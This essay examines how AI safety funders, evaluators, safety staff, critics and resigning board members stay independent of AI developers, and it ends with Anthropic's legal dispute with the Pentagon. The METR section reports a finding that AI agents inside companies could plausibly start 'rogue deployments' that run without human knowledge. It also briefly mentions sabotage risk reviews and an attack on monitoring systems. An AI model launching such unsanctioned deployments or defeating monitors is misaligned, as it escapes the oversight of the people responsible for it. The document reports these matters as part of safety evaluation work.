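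The grant soon had critics. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued that the sum meant little to OpenAI, which must therefore have wanted Open Philanthropy's endorsement. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. Open Philanthropy also hoped for legitimacy, because it thought that close involvement with a leading AI company would make work on AI risk more respectable. The grant could easily have made both OpenAI and work on AI risk look more legitimate.

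Open Philanthropy could choose not to renew the grant, but this was a weak threat because OpenAI had other donors. Open Philanthropy considered those donors an advantage, since it disliked providing too much of any group's income. That is sensible for a funder that doesn't want grantees to depend on it, but it reduces the funder's leverage.

Karnofsky's seat on OpenAI's board let him object in meetings but made it harder to object in public, because directors generally have to keep board discussions confidential. OpenAI's staff also reviewed Open Philanthropy's explanation of the grant before publication.

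Karnofsky was on OpenAI's board in 2019, when the company created a for-profit arm and took $1 billion from Microsoft. He left the board in 2021, after his wife, Daniela Amodei, co-founded Anthropic, where he later went to work. Open Philanthropy doesn't seem to have published the thorough review it had planned. Without it, outsiders can't tell whether he prevented something worse or had no influence as OpenAI became a different kind of company. A funder that buys a similar seat should promise at the start to publish its own assessment.

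### What evaluators may see and publish

Beth Barnes was one of OpenAI's most openly critical employees before she left in 2022 to found what became METR. According to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*, she thought that AI needed a neutral outside tester and that she would be more effective outside OpenAI.

At first METR had very little access. It tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before their release in the first half of 2023, but AI Lab Watch found no sign of special access after that (*AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, 2024). METR, quoted in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, described its early tests as informal and said it didn't yet have formal arrangements with any company.

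In January 2026, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues wrote that evaluators still often got limited access to models, limited information and little time. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't say what that means. Charnock and colleagues proposed a common way to describe levels of access, which would at least make it harder for a company to present a brief look at a finished product as a full evaluation.

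METR's own terms improved during 2026. For the *Sabotage Risk Report Opus 4.6 Review* (2026), Anthropic gave METR the unredacted version of a report on whether one of Anthropic's models might commit sabotage. METR could then comment on what Anthropic had removed from the public version. But METR was still reviewing Anthropic's own argument, and a company can control that kind of review more easily than an investigation that starts from scratch.

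For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents that run without human knowledge or permission, but couldn't yet make them hard to stop. It expected such deployments to become harder to stop within months.

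The companies had no right to approve this report, though they could remove or anonymise their own nonpublic information. Until they approved the use of that information, they could also leave the exercise without public notice. Readers therefore can't tell whether a fifth company began the exercise and dropped out. This is a serious weakness, because the company with the worst results has the strongest reason to leave. METR also treats some of its relationships with companies as confidential, so the public may not know which companies to ask.

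METR admitted that its need for good relations with the companies affected its choices. It offered the silent exit partly for this reason, challenged relatively few redactions, and left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Leaving out claims it couldn't defend is good practice. The silent exit did more damage, and METR could refuse to offer it next time.

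By the autumn, developers were offering outside evaluators a place inside their companies, but the terms were still in dispute. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what the evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the talks. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking to approve the full text of reports.

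Later that month Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic would still withhold customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture from them. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers of evaluator.

| Tier | Access | Right to publish | Evaluator named |
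|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Needs Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit |
| Second | More information | Needs no approval, but Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator can challenge in public | None |
| Third | Close to an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* adds that Anthropic is encouraging its staff to talk to METR as they would to colleagues who work on alignment. These conversations may matter more than the laptops, because people who work on a system every day often know about problems nobody has written down.

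The second and third tiers give evaluators reasonable independence, as do Apollo Research's November terms with OpenAI. The first tier is harder to defend. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after seeing its current review, so SecureBio has a reason to please the company it is assessing. It would be better to set in advance the conditions for moving up a tier.

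Either side can presumably end such an arrangement, but the evaluator has more to lose, since it would give up its access while the company would lose only a critic it had invited. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the company's directors, could offer some protection. It can demand an external audit of Anthropic's risk reports, but had not done so when The Next Web published *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

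Money is a smaller problem for METR than access. Without taking any from AI companies, it raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026, as its *Updates* records. Barnes has had more trouble finding people than money, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. In the October talks, the companies discussed protecting trade secrets by barring an evaluator embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. With so few qualified people, such a rule could leave some developers without a good evaluator.

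METR's record in 2026 is the best answer to the charge that such work merely shields developers from criticism. It published an unflattering finding about four companies, and in September its president, Chris Painter, gave the US Senate written testimony on incidents involving AI agents. Campaigners who would never work with OpenAI can use that evidence. But the evidence doesn't show that the companies became safer, and they could still cite METR's involvement as proof of their openness.

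### Safety teams inside companies

An employee on a safety team can often learn more than an outside evaluator, but has less freedom. The company pays the team, decides what it works on and can close it. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a new team working on the control of superintelligent AI. It disbanded the team the following May, after the team's two leaders had left.

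Members of a safety team can resign whenever they like, but they usually need the company's permission to publish research, and they must still keep its secrets after they leave. Until May 2024 OpenAI also asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after journalists reported it.

It is hard to tell how free current employees feel to speak out. Someone at a leading company told Tegmark that he would have signed the 2025 statement if he hadn't feared the effect on his career. An OpenAI employee replied that colleagues should feel free to sign. As far as this employee knew, nobody had suffered for signing an earlier petition in favour of SB 1047, a California AI safety bill. The employee opposed the statement, however, arguing that it was vague and that a ban might drive development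 into secrecy. Another commenter pointed out that people might worry about how the company would treat them later, and that no colleague could offer guarantees about that.

Tegmark suggested that employees could tell him privately that they would sign if a certain number of colleagues did, so nobody would have to go first. Safety teams could use the same method inside a company, for example to object together to a rushed release.

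Ellen also overlooks that insiders can help outsiders gain access. METR's three-week attack on Anthropic's monitoring systems happened because an Anthropic employee proposed it. If everyone who cared about safety had refused to work there, METR might never have found the vulnerabilities it did. This is only one case, but it suggests that a safety job is easier to justify when the person in it can bring in independent scrutiny than when the work is mainly making the product more reliable.

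### OpenAI's subpoenas to nonprofit critics

A developer can have power even over groups that keep their distance from it. In 2025 OpenAI was fighting a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, one of its founders, over its shift from a nonprofit to a profit-making business. As part of that case, it sent subpoenas for documents or testimony to nonprofits that had criticised its plans. NBC News counted at least seven such groups, including Encode, the Midas Project and the Future of Life Institute.

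Encode had only a few staff and was campaigning for SB 53, a California bill on AI safety. Its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said that a sheriff's deputy came to his home one evening in August with a subpoena from OpenAI. The company wanted his private messages with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. Calvin accused OpenAI of using Musk's lawsuit to intimidate the bill's supporters.

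OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's side, and that OpenAI wanted to know who was behind its critics. That could justify asking whether Musk had funded them, and Calvin accepted that a demand limited to this question might have been made in good faith. Encode and the Midas Project both said they had received no money from Musk. The Future of Life Institute had accepted a large donation from him years earlier, so the question was less far-fetched in its case. But it is hard to see why OpenAI needed Calvin's messages to legislators about a safety bill to defend itself against Musk.

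None of these groups relied on OpenAI for money or access, so it couldn't silence them by cutting either off. They kept criticising it, and SB 53 became law that September. To that extent they stayed independent, but this took time and legal help, which a company of OpenAI's size can spare far more easily. The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, said the subpoena also made it harder for his group to get insurance.

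The dispute also tested how freely insiders could speak. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that the subpoenas didn't "seem great" and that he might be risking his career by saying so. He kept his job, which could encourage his colleagues, though a junior employee might reasonably have felt less safe.

Critics can prepare for this kind of pressure by arranging legal help and keeping records of who funds them. Protecting their sources is harder. A group that works from published documents has few confidential sources to expose, but one that relies on current or former employees has to assume that a court might order it to hand over their messages, and that risk will deter some of them from writing.

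## What happened when people resigned from company bodies?

A few public resignations between 2013 and 2026 give some idea of when leaving a technology company, or a body that advises it, changes what the company does. Several concerned privacy or police technology rather than catastrophic risks from AI, but the people who resigned faced much the same choice as an AI evaluator.

### Leaving a shared forum

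The Global Network Initiative began in 2008 as a forum for internet companies, human rights groups, academics and investors to work out how to respond when governments demanded censorship or users' data. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, had spent two years helping to negotiate its principles. EFF resigned on 10 October 2013, after the former intelligence contractor Edward Snowden leaked documents about NSA surveillance.

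EFF (2013) explained in its resignation letter that secret government orders prevented the companies from telling other members what they had been forced to do. EFF therefore couldn't keep signing joint statements about the security of the companies' products, and it no longer trusted outside audits to uncover the problems. It said it would stay out until there were "serious reforms" of American surveillance. It didn't ask other groups to follow, and it planned to keep advising the companies directly.

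The initiative continued without EFF. It replied that it was growing and had just admitted six new members and observers, according to Computerworld's *NSA surveillance revelations prompt EFF resignation from Global Network Initiative*. In January 2014 it published its first full assessments of Google, Microsoft and Yahoo. As EFF had warned, the independent firms that carried out these assessments could not examine national security requests in the United States (Human Rights Watch, 2014), and EFF's resignation had not changed that.

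The companies did become more open a few weeks later. Under a deal with the US Justice Department, they could publish how many secret orders they received, though only in bands of 1,000 and at least six months late. Yahoo disclosed that orders for its users' content had covered between 30,000 and 30,999 accounts in the first half of 2013. It is unclear how much EFF's resignation, less than four months earlier, contributed to this change, because the initiative had already asked 21 governments to allow such disclosures. The companies also had a strong commercial motive. *Internet firms release data on NSA requests* (Liedtke, 2014) describes their fear that worried customers would spend less time online and see fewer advertisements.

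A research centre at New York University left the same forum in February 2016, more than two years after EFF. In *NYU Center for Business and Human Rights resigns its membership*, Labowitz and Posner (2016) complained that the forum was agreeing terms for admitting telecoms companies before it had dealt with its own problems. The centre still didn't trust the forum's assessments and wanted, among other things, a credible and transparent system for checking whether companies met human rights standards.

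Access Now, an international digital rights group, left the Partnership on AI on 13 October 2020. Large technology companies had founded the partnership in 2016, and by 2020 it had more than 100 members, over half of them nonprofit, civic or human rights groups. In its resignation letter, Access Now said that after a year as a member it hadn't seen the partnership change how companies behaved, and that civil society's role was shrinking. It also wanted a ban on facial recognition that enables mass surveillance, and the partnership had taken no position on such a ban.

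The partnership's director, Terah Lyons, told VentureBeat (2020) that changing an industry takes time and that some companies had already made small changes. She declined to name the companies in some of her examples, which made her claim hard to check. She also defended the decision to take no position on facial recognition. The American Civil Liberties Union, Amnesty International and EFF, which had all led or supported bans on it, were still members, so the partnership could lose Access Now without losing that point of view. It might have found it much harder to accept if all four had left together.

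Amazon and Microsoft had already announced in June 2020, during mass protests in the United States, that they would temporarily stop selling facial recognition to police. Access Now could reasonably conclude that public pressure worked better than membership, even if its own resignation changed little.

### Google's nine-day council

On 26 March 2019 Google announced a council of eight outsiders to advise it on difficult issues such as facial recognition. The company promised four meetings that year, starting in April (Walker, 2019, *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*). Google ended the council on 4 April, before the first meeting.

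One member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, resigned within a week of the announcement. According to Mobile World Live, he said the council wasn't the "right forum" for assessing ethical issues. Segal (2019) reports that 2,476 Google employees signed a petition to remove another member, Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. They objected to her views on immigration and LGBTQ rights. Critics also disliked the choice of a drone company's chief executive.

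Acquisti's resignation probably mattered less than the petition from Google employees, who hadn't resigned and whom the company needed. They had asked Google to remove one person, but it closed the whole council. Joanna Bryson, a member who had stayed, thought this was a real loss. She recalls in *What We Lost When We Lost Google ATEAC* (2019) that the council was going to spend an entire day testing Google's internal policy on face recognition. Google said it would find other ways to get outside opinions. Even so, a company may respond to attacks on a badly chosen advisory body by getting rid of the advice.

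### Axon's ethics board

Axon makes Tasers (electric stun weapons) and most of the body cameras that American police wear. Its AI ethics board could only advise, but the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) credits the board with keeping facial recognition off Axon's products and getting the company to withdraw a tool for collecting data from social media. Members also saw what Axon was thinking of building and could warn the public and legislators about it.

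In spring 2022 the board voted 8–4 against a small trial of drones armed with Tasers. In the trial, police would have used a drone only where it might save an officer from firing a gun. The board knew Axon might go ahead anyway, so it also specified what controls the trial would need. On 2 June, nine days after a gunman killed 21 people at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced a far larger plan. It wanted to station armed drones in schools and other public places and link them to surveillance cameras.

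Axon's ethics board had never considered using Taser-armed drones against mass shootings. According to The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023), the board's former chair, Barry Friedman, had begged Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, to consult the board before announcing the plan, as Axon's agreed procedures required.

On Sunday 5 June, a board member told Reuters that nine of the 12 members, including him, were resigning. Axon then announced that it was pausing the Taser drone project, according to Al Arabiya's *Axon halts Taser drone work* (2022). The nine published their joint statement the next day.

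The timing suggests that the resignations helped cause the pause, but they weren't the only pressure on Axon. EFF (2022), which employed one of the nine, also thanked the people who had protested on social media. Pausing was also easy because Axon had nothing to take off the market. Smith described the school drone to Police Magazine as "an idea, not a product".

Axon remained interested in armed drones after the pause. In January 2023 the former board members published a report arguing that local lawmakers should have to approve such drones and that a human should make every decision to use force. That April, ten months after the pause, Axon said it still saw opportunities for robots with "less-lethal" weapons. In July it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian company that makes drones and ground robots. In September it told The Markup that it was still exploring the Taser drone but had none for sale.

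Axon had also replaced the board with an advisory council led by an Axon executive. The council's reports and operating principles weren't on Axon's website in 2023. Smith still praised the council in October 2026, telling police leaders that its recommendations hadn't always been easy to hear, according to Police1's *Axon CEO Rick Smith urges police leaders to help shape the future* (2026). That may be true, but outsiders could check the old board's advice more easily because the board published it.

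In December 2025 Axon began testing facial recognition on police body cameras in Edmonton, Canada, with a watch list of about 7,000 people. In 2019 the old board had persuaded Axon to drop this technology. Friedman told the Associated Press that the company was going ahead without enough public debate or testing. He could still criticise Axon from outside, but the company no longer had to consult him.

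The board achieved its longest-lasting result while its members were still serving. Its advice on facial recognition held for about six years, while its members' resignation stopped the drone project for less than one. The comparison favours staying, but it isn't entirely fair, because facial recognition was less accurate in 2019 and large technology companies were also coming under pressure not to sell it to the police. Axon also kept researching the technology in the laboratory throughout.

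### OpenAI and Anthropic

In May 2024 Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike announced within days of each other that they were leaving OpenAI, which then disbanded the team they had led to work on controlling superintelligent AI. Leike wrote that OpenAI's "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", according to NBC Los Angeles. Sam Altman said he was sad to see Leike go and that the company had more to do, but he didn't announce any change that would have answered Leike's complaint.

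The departures did lead to a different change. Reporters wondered why former employees weren't saying what had gone wrong, and Kelsey Piper of Vox traced their silence to an exit agreement in which they promised never to criticise OpenAI. Even admitting that the agreement existed would break it, according to her account in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who quit because he had lost trust in OpenAI's leaders, was apparently the first person to refuse to sign. Piper also obtained documents with executives' signatures, which made it difficult for OpenAI to blame a misunderstanding.

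On 23 May, the week after Piper's first report, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel shares they had already earned. It promised to remove the ban on criticism from its standard paperwork and to release people who had signed it, unless the company had also agreed not to criticise them. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that the release covered a majority of past employees, so some may still have been bound.

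This is probably the clearest success among these cases, though it depended on a former employee willing to risk his shares and on a reporter with documents. Former employees still had reasons to be careful, because OpenAI controlled when they could sell their shares and in 2025 subpoenaed a campaigner's messages with some of them. The new terms also did not address the priorities Leike had criticised.

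Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned on 9 February 2026. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Safeguards Lead Sharma Steps Down Over Values and Risk* quotes his warning that "the world is in peril" from AI, bioweapons and other connected crises. He said he wanted work that better fitted his values. Northeast Herald's *World in peril* (2026) reports that commentators guessed Anthropic had compromised on safety. But his warning covered many dangers and identified no particular decision that Anthropic could reverse, and no clear change followed.

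Sharma's post drew about one million views in two days, and Leike's had drawn 6.1 million. In September 2026, a post by Jacob Coxon passed 100 million views within days. Fortune (2026) attributes the reach of Coxon's post more to the political climate than to its argument, which more senior people had already made at least four times since 2023. People who resign have little control over the political climate.

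### Comparing the departures

All of these departures were public, so comparing them can't show whether publicity helps. They differ in whether people left together, whether they objected to one decision that the company could reverse, and whether they could disclose evidence.

| Departure | Joint? | One reversible decision? | Evidence they could disclose | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EFF, 2013 | No | No, it objected to government secrecy | Little beyond the Snowden leaks | More disclosure, mostly for other reasons |
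| Google's council, 2019 | One resignation, plus a staff petition | Yes, the choice of members | Members' public records | Google closed the council |
| Access Now, 2020 | No | No, it objected to the partnership's whole approach | Its own experience as a member | No clear change |
| Axon's board, 2022 | Yes, nine of 12 | Yes, the drone plan | The board's vote and Axon's failure to consult | A pause, then renewed interest within a year |
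| Leike, OpenAI, 2024 | No, but Sutskever left the same week | No, he objected to priorities | A general account | No clear change in priorities |
| Kokotajlo, OpenAI, 2024 | No | Yes, the exit terms | The terms he had refused, and documents that Vox obtained | OpenAI dropped most of the terms |
| Sharma, Anthropic, 2026 | No | No | A general warning | No clear change |

Axon and OpenAI gave way quickly when critics objected to something specific and could back it up. Resigning together probably helped at Axon, because nobody could dismiss nine of 12 members as one unhappy person. But OpenAI changed its exit terms without a joint resignation, so acting together isn't always necessary. The two OpenAI rows are the most useful comparison because they involve the same company in the same month. Vox could print the exit contract, and OpenAI fixed it, but OpenAI didn't fix the cultural problems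 that Leike could only describe.

A less encouraging explanation for this pattern is that the demands companies met were also the easiest to meet. Axon paused a product it hadn't built, and OpenAI gave up contract terms that had become more embarrassing than useful. Making safety a higher priority than new products would have been much harder for OpenAI, and it might have refused even if Leike had published detailed evidence. People who resign over a narrow complaint are more likely to get what they ask for, but it may not matter very much.

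Seven cases are too few to distinguish between these explanations, and they aren't representative. Quiet departures are mostly missing because neither side announces them. Holden Karnofsky's departure from OpenAI's board in 2021 is a partial exception, since the public knows that he left but not what he achieved there. Some quiet departures may have worked better than public ones, because a company can make concessions in private without looking weak. Successful threats to resign are also missing, since nobody had to leave.

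EFF, Access Now and the NYU centre left forums whose many other members could carry on without them. An evaluator that stopped working with a single developer might have more effect, provided it was free to say why. It should secure that freedom before it starts work, while the developer still wants its agreement.

Axon's board members might also have got more by suspending their work instead of resigning. Axon announced its pause before they had published their statement, which contained no demands. During a suspension, they could have offered to return once Axon promised in writing not to resume the project without an independent review. Axon might have refused, but it would have had to do so while the press was still paying attention.

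## What can an organisation do when a government turns against it?

Axon's board members could choose when to leave. Anthropic wanted to keep working for the US military but refused to allow two uses of its technology, and the government tried to shut it out of all federal business. Anthropic is far richer than any nonprofit in the field, but this is the best-documented case of an organisation trying to keep working with a hostile government while holding to its red lines, because its lawsuits made private emails, memos and negotiating positions public.

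### Anthropic's two refusals

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in 2024. Judge Rita Lin describes the relationship in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic earned a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than those for ordinary customers, and by January 2026 they allowed offensive cyber operations. But they had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human making the decision.

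In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Claude wasn't reliable enough for such weapons, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address. For three months he exchanged emails and draft clauses with Emil Michael, the under secretary responsible for research. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it preferred one.

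They were also arguing in public by then. In January Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war (the Trump administration's name for the defence secretary), ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract. Amodei published an essay that month calling for firm limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's leaders, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called their concerns "understandable". He then gave them three days to agree. If they refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or might use a law on essential production to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because one treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as indispensable.

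Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon and some others up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth also forbade any company that did business with the military from doing business with Anthropic. Within hours OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two separate laws. Michael had called Anthropic hostile in his four-page memo behind one of the designations, but the day after Hegseth signed them, he emailed Amodei to say that he thought the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

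### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because challenges under the two laws follow different routes. According to Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures*, a challenge under the 2018 Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act goes directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic challenged the other designation, Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors in Lin's trial court in San Francisco.

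| | Military supply-chain law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Enacted | 2011 | 2018 |
| Applies to | The Pentagon's national security systems | Purchasing across the federal government |
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct it covers | Sabotage, maliciously adding unwanted functions, or otherwise subverting a system | Sabotage, maliciously adding unwanted functions, extracting data, or otherwise manipulating a product |
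| Result for Anthropic | Lin struck down the designation on 27 August | The D.C. Circuit upheld the designation, 2–1, on 25 September |

Lin decided that the 2011 law was about covert attacks, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms of sale openly. The government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than other companies' AI models. Anthropic couldn't see what the Pentagon typed into Claude, and it couldn't change or switch off a model the Pentagon was already using. Hegseth had also failed to explain to Congress, as the law requires, why milder measures wouldn't work.

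Lin also found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech. Trump and Hegseth had attacked the company's ideology and rhetoric in their announcements, and Michael's memo cited its "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason it had become a risk. The government admitted that Hegseth had no legal power to stop military contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. Lin blocked the designation, Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. She left the Pentagon free to buy its AI elsewhere, and rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

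The D.C. Circuit appeals court considered only the 2018 law in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), and its decision depended on the meaning of "manipulate". Anthropic argued that the word had to mean something underhand because it was listed beside "sabotage" and "maliciously". Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, disagreed and held that Anthropic manipulates Claude whenever it trains the model to refuse a task. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas as accepting that the company did this with "noble intentions", which made no difference on his reading of the law.

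Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant to stop threats such as foreign sabotage, not to reach an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being labelled a national security threat, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

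The wording of the two laws explains how one designation could fall while the other stood, but not why the courts disagreed about retaliation. Both courts knew that the Pentagon had kept negotiating after Amodei spoke out. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the appeals majority took this as a sign that his speech wasn't the problem, and concluded that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term. Lin thought the Pentagon might well have made a quiet deal after punishing Anthropic in public, which made the punishment look more like retaliation. Her reading fits Hegseth's and Michael's words better, though the contract term clearly mattered to the Pentagon too.

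The two courts also saw the technical risk differently. Lin accepted that the two limits on military use were only contractual promises, which Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. Katsas worried that Anthropic could enforce them by training the model to refuse. Both points could be true, since a company that can't change a model already in use can still train the next version differently. The Pentagon and its contractors reduce this risk by testing each version before using it, but they could miss a refusal that occurs only in a rare situation, such as one that might arise in battle.

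Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October for a rehearing, if necessary by the full court. It argued that the ruling had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that could cover every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no legal questions of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Courts rarely grant such requests, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects this one to succeed because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision by early December.

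For now, the Pentagon can bar its contractors from using Claude in Pentagon work, but they can still use it in work for other customers. Lin's permanent injunction still protects Anthropic from the wider bans, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* explains.

### Who should decide how the military uses AI?

The Pentagon's case is partly about democracy. Voters choose the president, Congress writes the laws, and courts can enforce them, while nobody outside Anthropic chose Amodei. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said that authority over the military belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company", according to MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic's Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting*. People who like Anthropic's limits might object if a company whose values they disliked used the same power, for instance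 by refusing to let the army use its software to defend an ally.

Another, practical argument is that commanders need to know their equipment will work. Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that an overly constrained model might shut down and cause an operation to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the military would have to call the company in real time for an exception to a red line. After an overseas military operation, an Anthropic executive also asked a contractor about Claude's part in it. Amodei later told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use, but an officer could reasonably wonder whether it would object to the next one.

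Anthropic accepted that the military, not a private company, makes military decisions. It claimed only that it could decline to sell its product for two purposes and explain why. A manufacturer often knows better than its customer when a product will fail, and a lawful use can still be beyond what the product can safely do. A promise to obey the law also gives limited protection when technology changes faster than the law. For example, it won't stop the government from using AI to combine location records it has bought on millions of people if no law forbids this.

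The Pentagon's argument justifies buying from another company. It can also justify telling contractors not to build Claude into a weapon, since the Pentagon would otherwise be relying on a model whose limits it had rejected. It doesn't justify stopping the housing finance regulator from using Claude, or a company that makes army boots from using it for its accounts. Those measures look much more like punishment, and the government hasn't seriously defended the order covering contractors' unrelated business.

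Each side has sometimes oversimplified the dispute. On 20 November Michael told CNBC that Anthropic's terms prevented the Pentagon from using Claude to develop weapons, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). But RedState lists weapons development among the uses Anthropic had allowed. In an internal memo leaked in March, Amodei suggested that the Pentagon disfavoured Anthropic partly because the company hadn't supported Trump. That may be true, but it leaves out a real disagreement about who controls a military tool.

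### What the red lines achieved

Anthropic's red lines probably haven't stopped the Pentagon from doing anything. Hegseth had told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers and that none had raised the same concerns, and rivals soon took up the classified work. Amodei's leaked memo dismissed the "safety layer" in OpenAI's reported deal as "safety theater". Even if he was wrong about that, Anthropic's refusal didn't visibly change the Pentagon's demand for all lawful uses. The Pentagon was still using Anthropic's models in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed, Freedom Bunker reports, citing CNBC.

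A red line works best when the government can't easily find another supplier who will cross it. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities, but their employers didn't refuse the work. If the three companies had announced the same two limits before the Pentagon set its deadline, Hegseth would have had much less leverage. Competing companies would need legal advice before agreeing on such limits, since antitrust law restricts agreements between rivals about what they will sell.

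The refusal did keep Anthropic from helping with two things it thought wrong or unsafe. In Lepora and Goodin's terms, the company avoided contributing, which can matter even when someone else contributes instead. The refusal also showed staff and customers that the company would give up money for a stated principle. Because Anthropic refused publicly, people also learned what the Pentagon had asked for.

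If Lin is right about the government's motives, speaking publicly may have brought on the punishment. Silence wouldn't have helped if Katsas is right that the Pentagon was reacting to the refusal itself. But Anthropic's public statements were also central to its free speech claim, which won in San Francisco. An organisation that refuses in private avoids a public fight but may have less legal protection if the government punishes it anyway. It should at least keep a written record of its reasons and of any offer to help with a handover. Amodei's emails, for example, supported Lin's view that the private talks had been respectful.

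The dispute has also made red lines riskier for other companies. National Law Review suggests that, on the majority's reading, the government could treat a software company as a supply-chain risk because the company can cut off customers who don't pay. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) asks whether a logistics firm could face the same label for refusing to send staff into a war zone without enough protection. Anthropic isn't to blame for the ruling, but smaller suppliers may now hesitate to set limits they could have set quietly in 2025.

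Meanwhile, other parts of the government kept working with Anthropic. The company briefed officials on Mythos, its model for finding software flaws, and gave agencies access. By April the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use it, according to news reports that Lin cites. Anthropic also kept its agreement to let the government's testing institute examine its models, and Amodei later signed the White House accord. Other officials found Anthropic useful enough to want to keep it despite one department's hostility, and Lin's early injunction in March removed the legal obstacle.

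Cutting all ties with the government in protest would not have won Anthropic better terms from the Pentagon. But keeping them weakened its protest a little, since the administration could punish the company and still get its help with cybersecurity. On balance, Anthropic was probably right to keep working with the government where it could, because better defences against hacking protect many people who are not involved in the dispute.

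Few organisations could have afforded this. Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business. More than a hundred corporate customers contacted it, worried about the government's actions, and one partner stopped using Claude for a contract with the drug regulator. Yet on 19 November Anthropic raised $81.3 billion by selling shares, according to *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a report in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul. That is about 400 times the maximum value of its Pentagon contract. The sale doesn't prove the government's measures were harmless, because Lin had blocked the most damaging ones within a month.

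A nonprofit with ten employees would struggle to pay for two federal lawsuits at once, and might have to settle before any judge ruled, even with a good case. It would be safer if it arranged donated legal help in advance, kept several months of spare funds, and could survive losing any single government contract. A nonprofit that sells nothing to the government has an advantage over Anthropic. It has no contracts to lose, and a supply-chain law gives officials little to use against it, though they can still stop talking to it.

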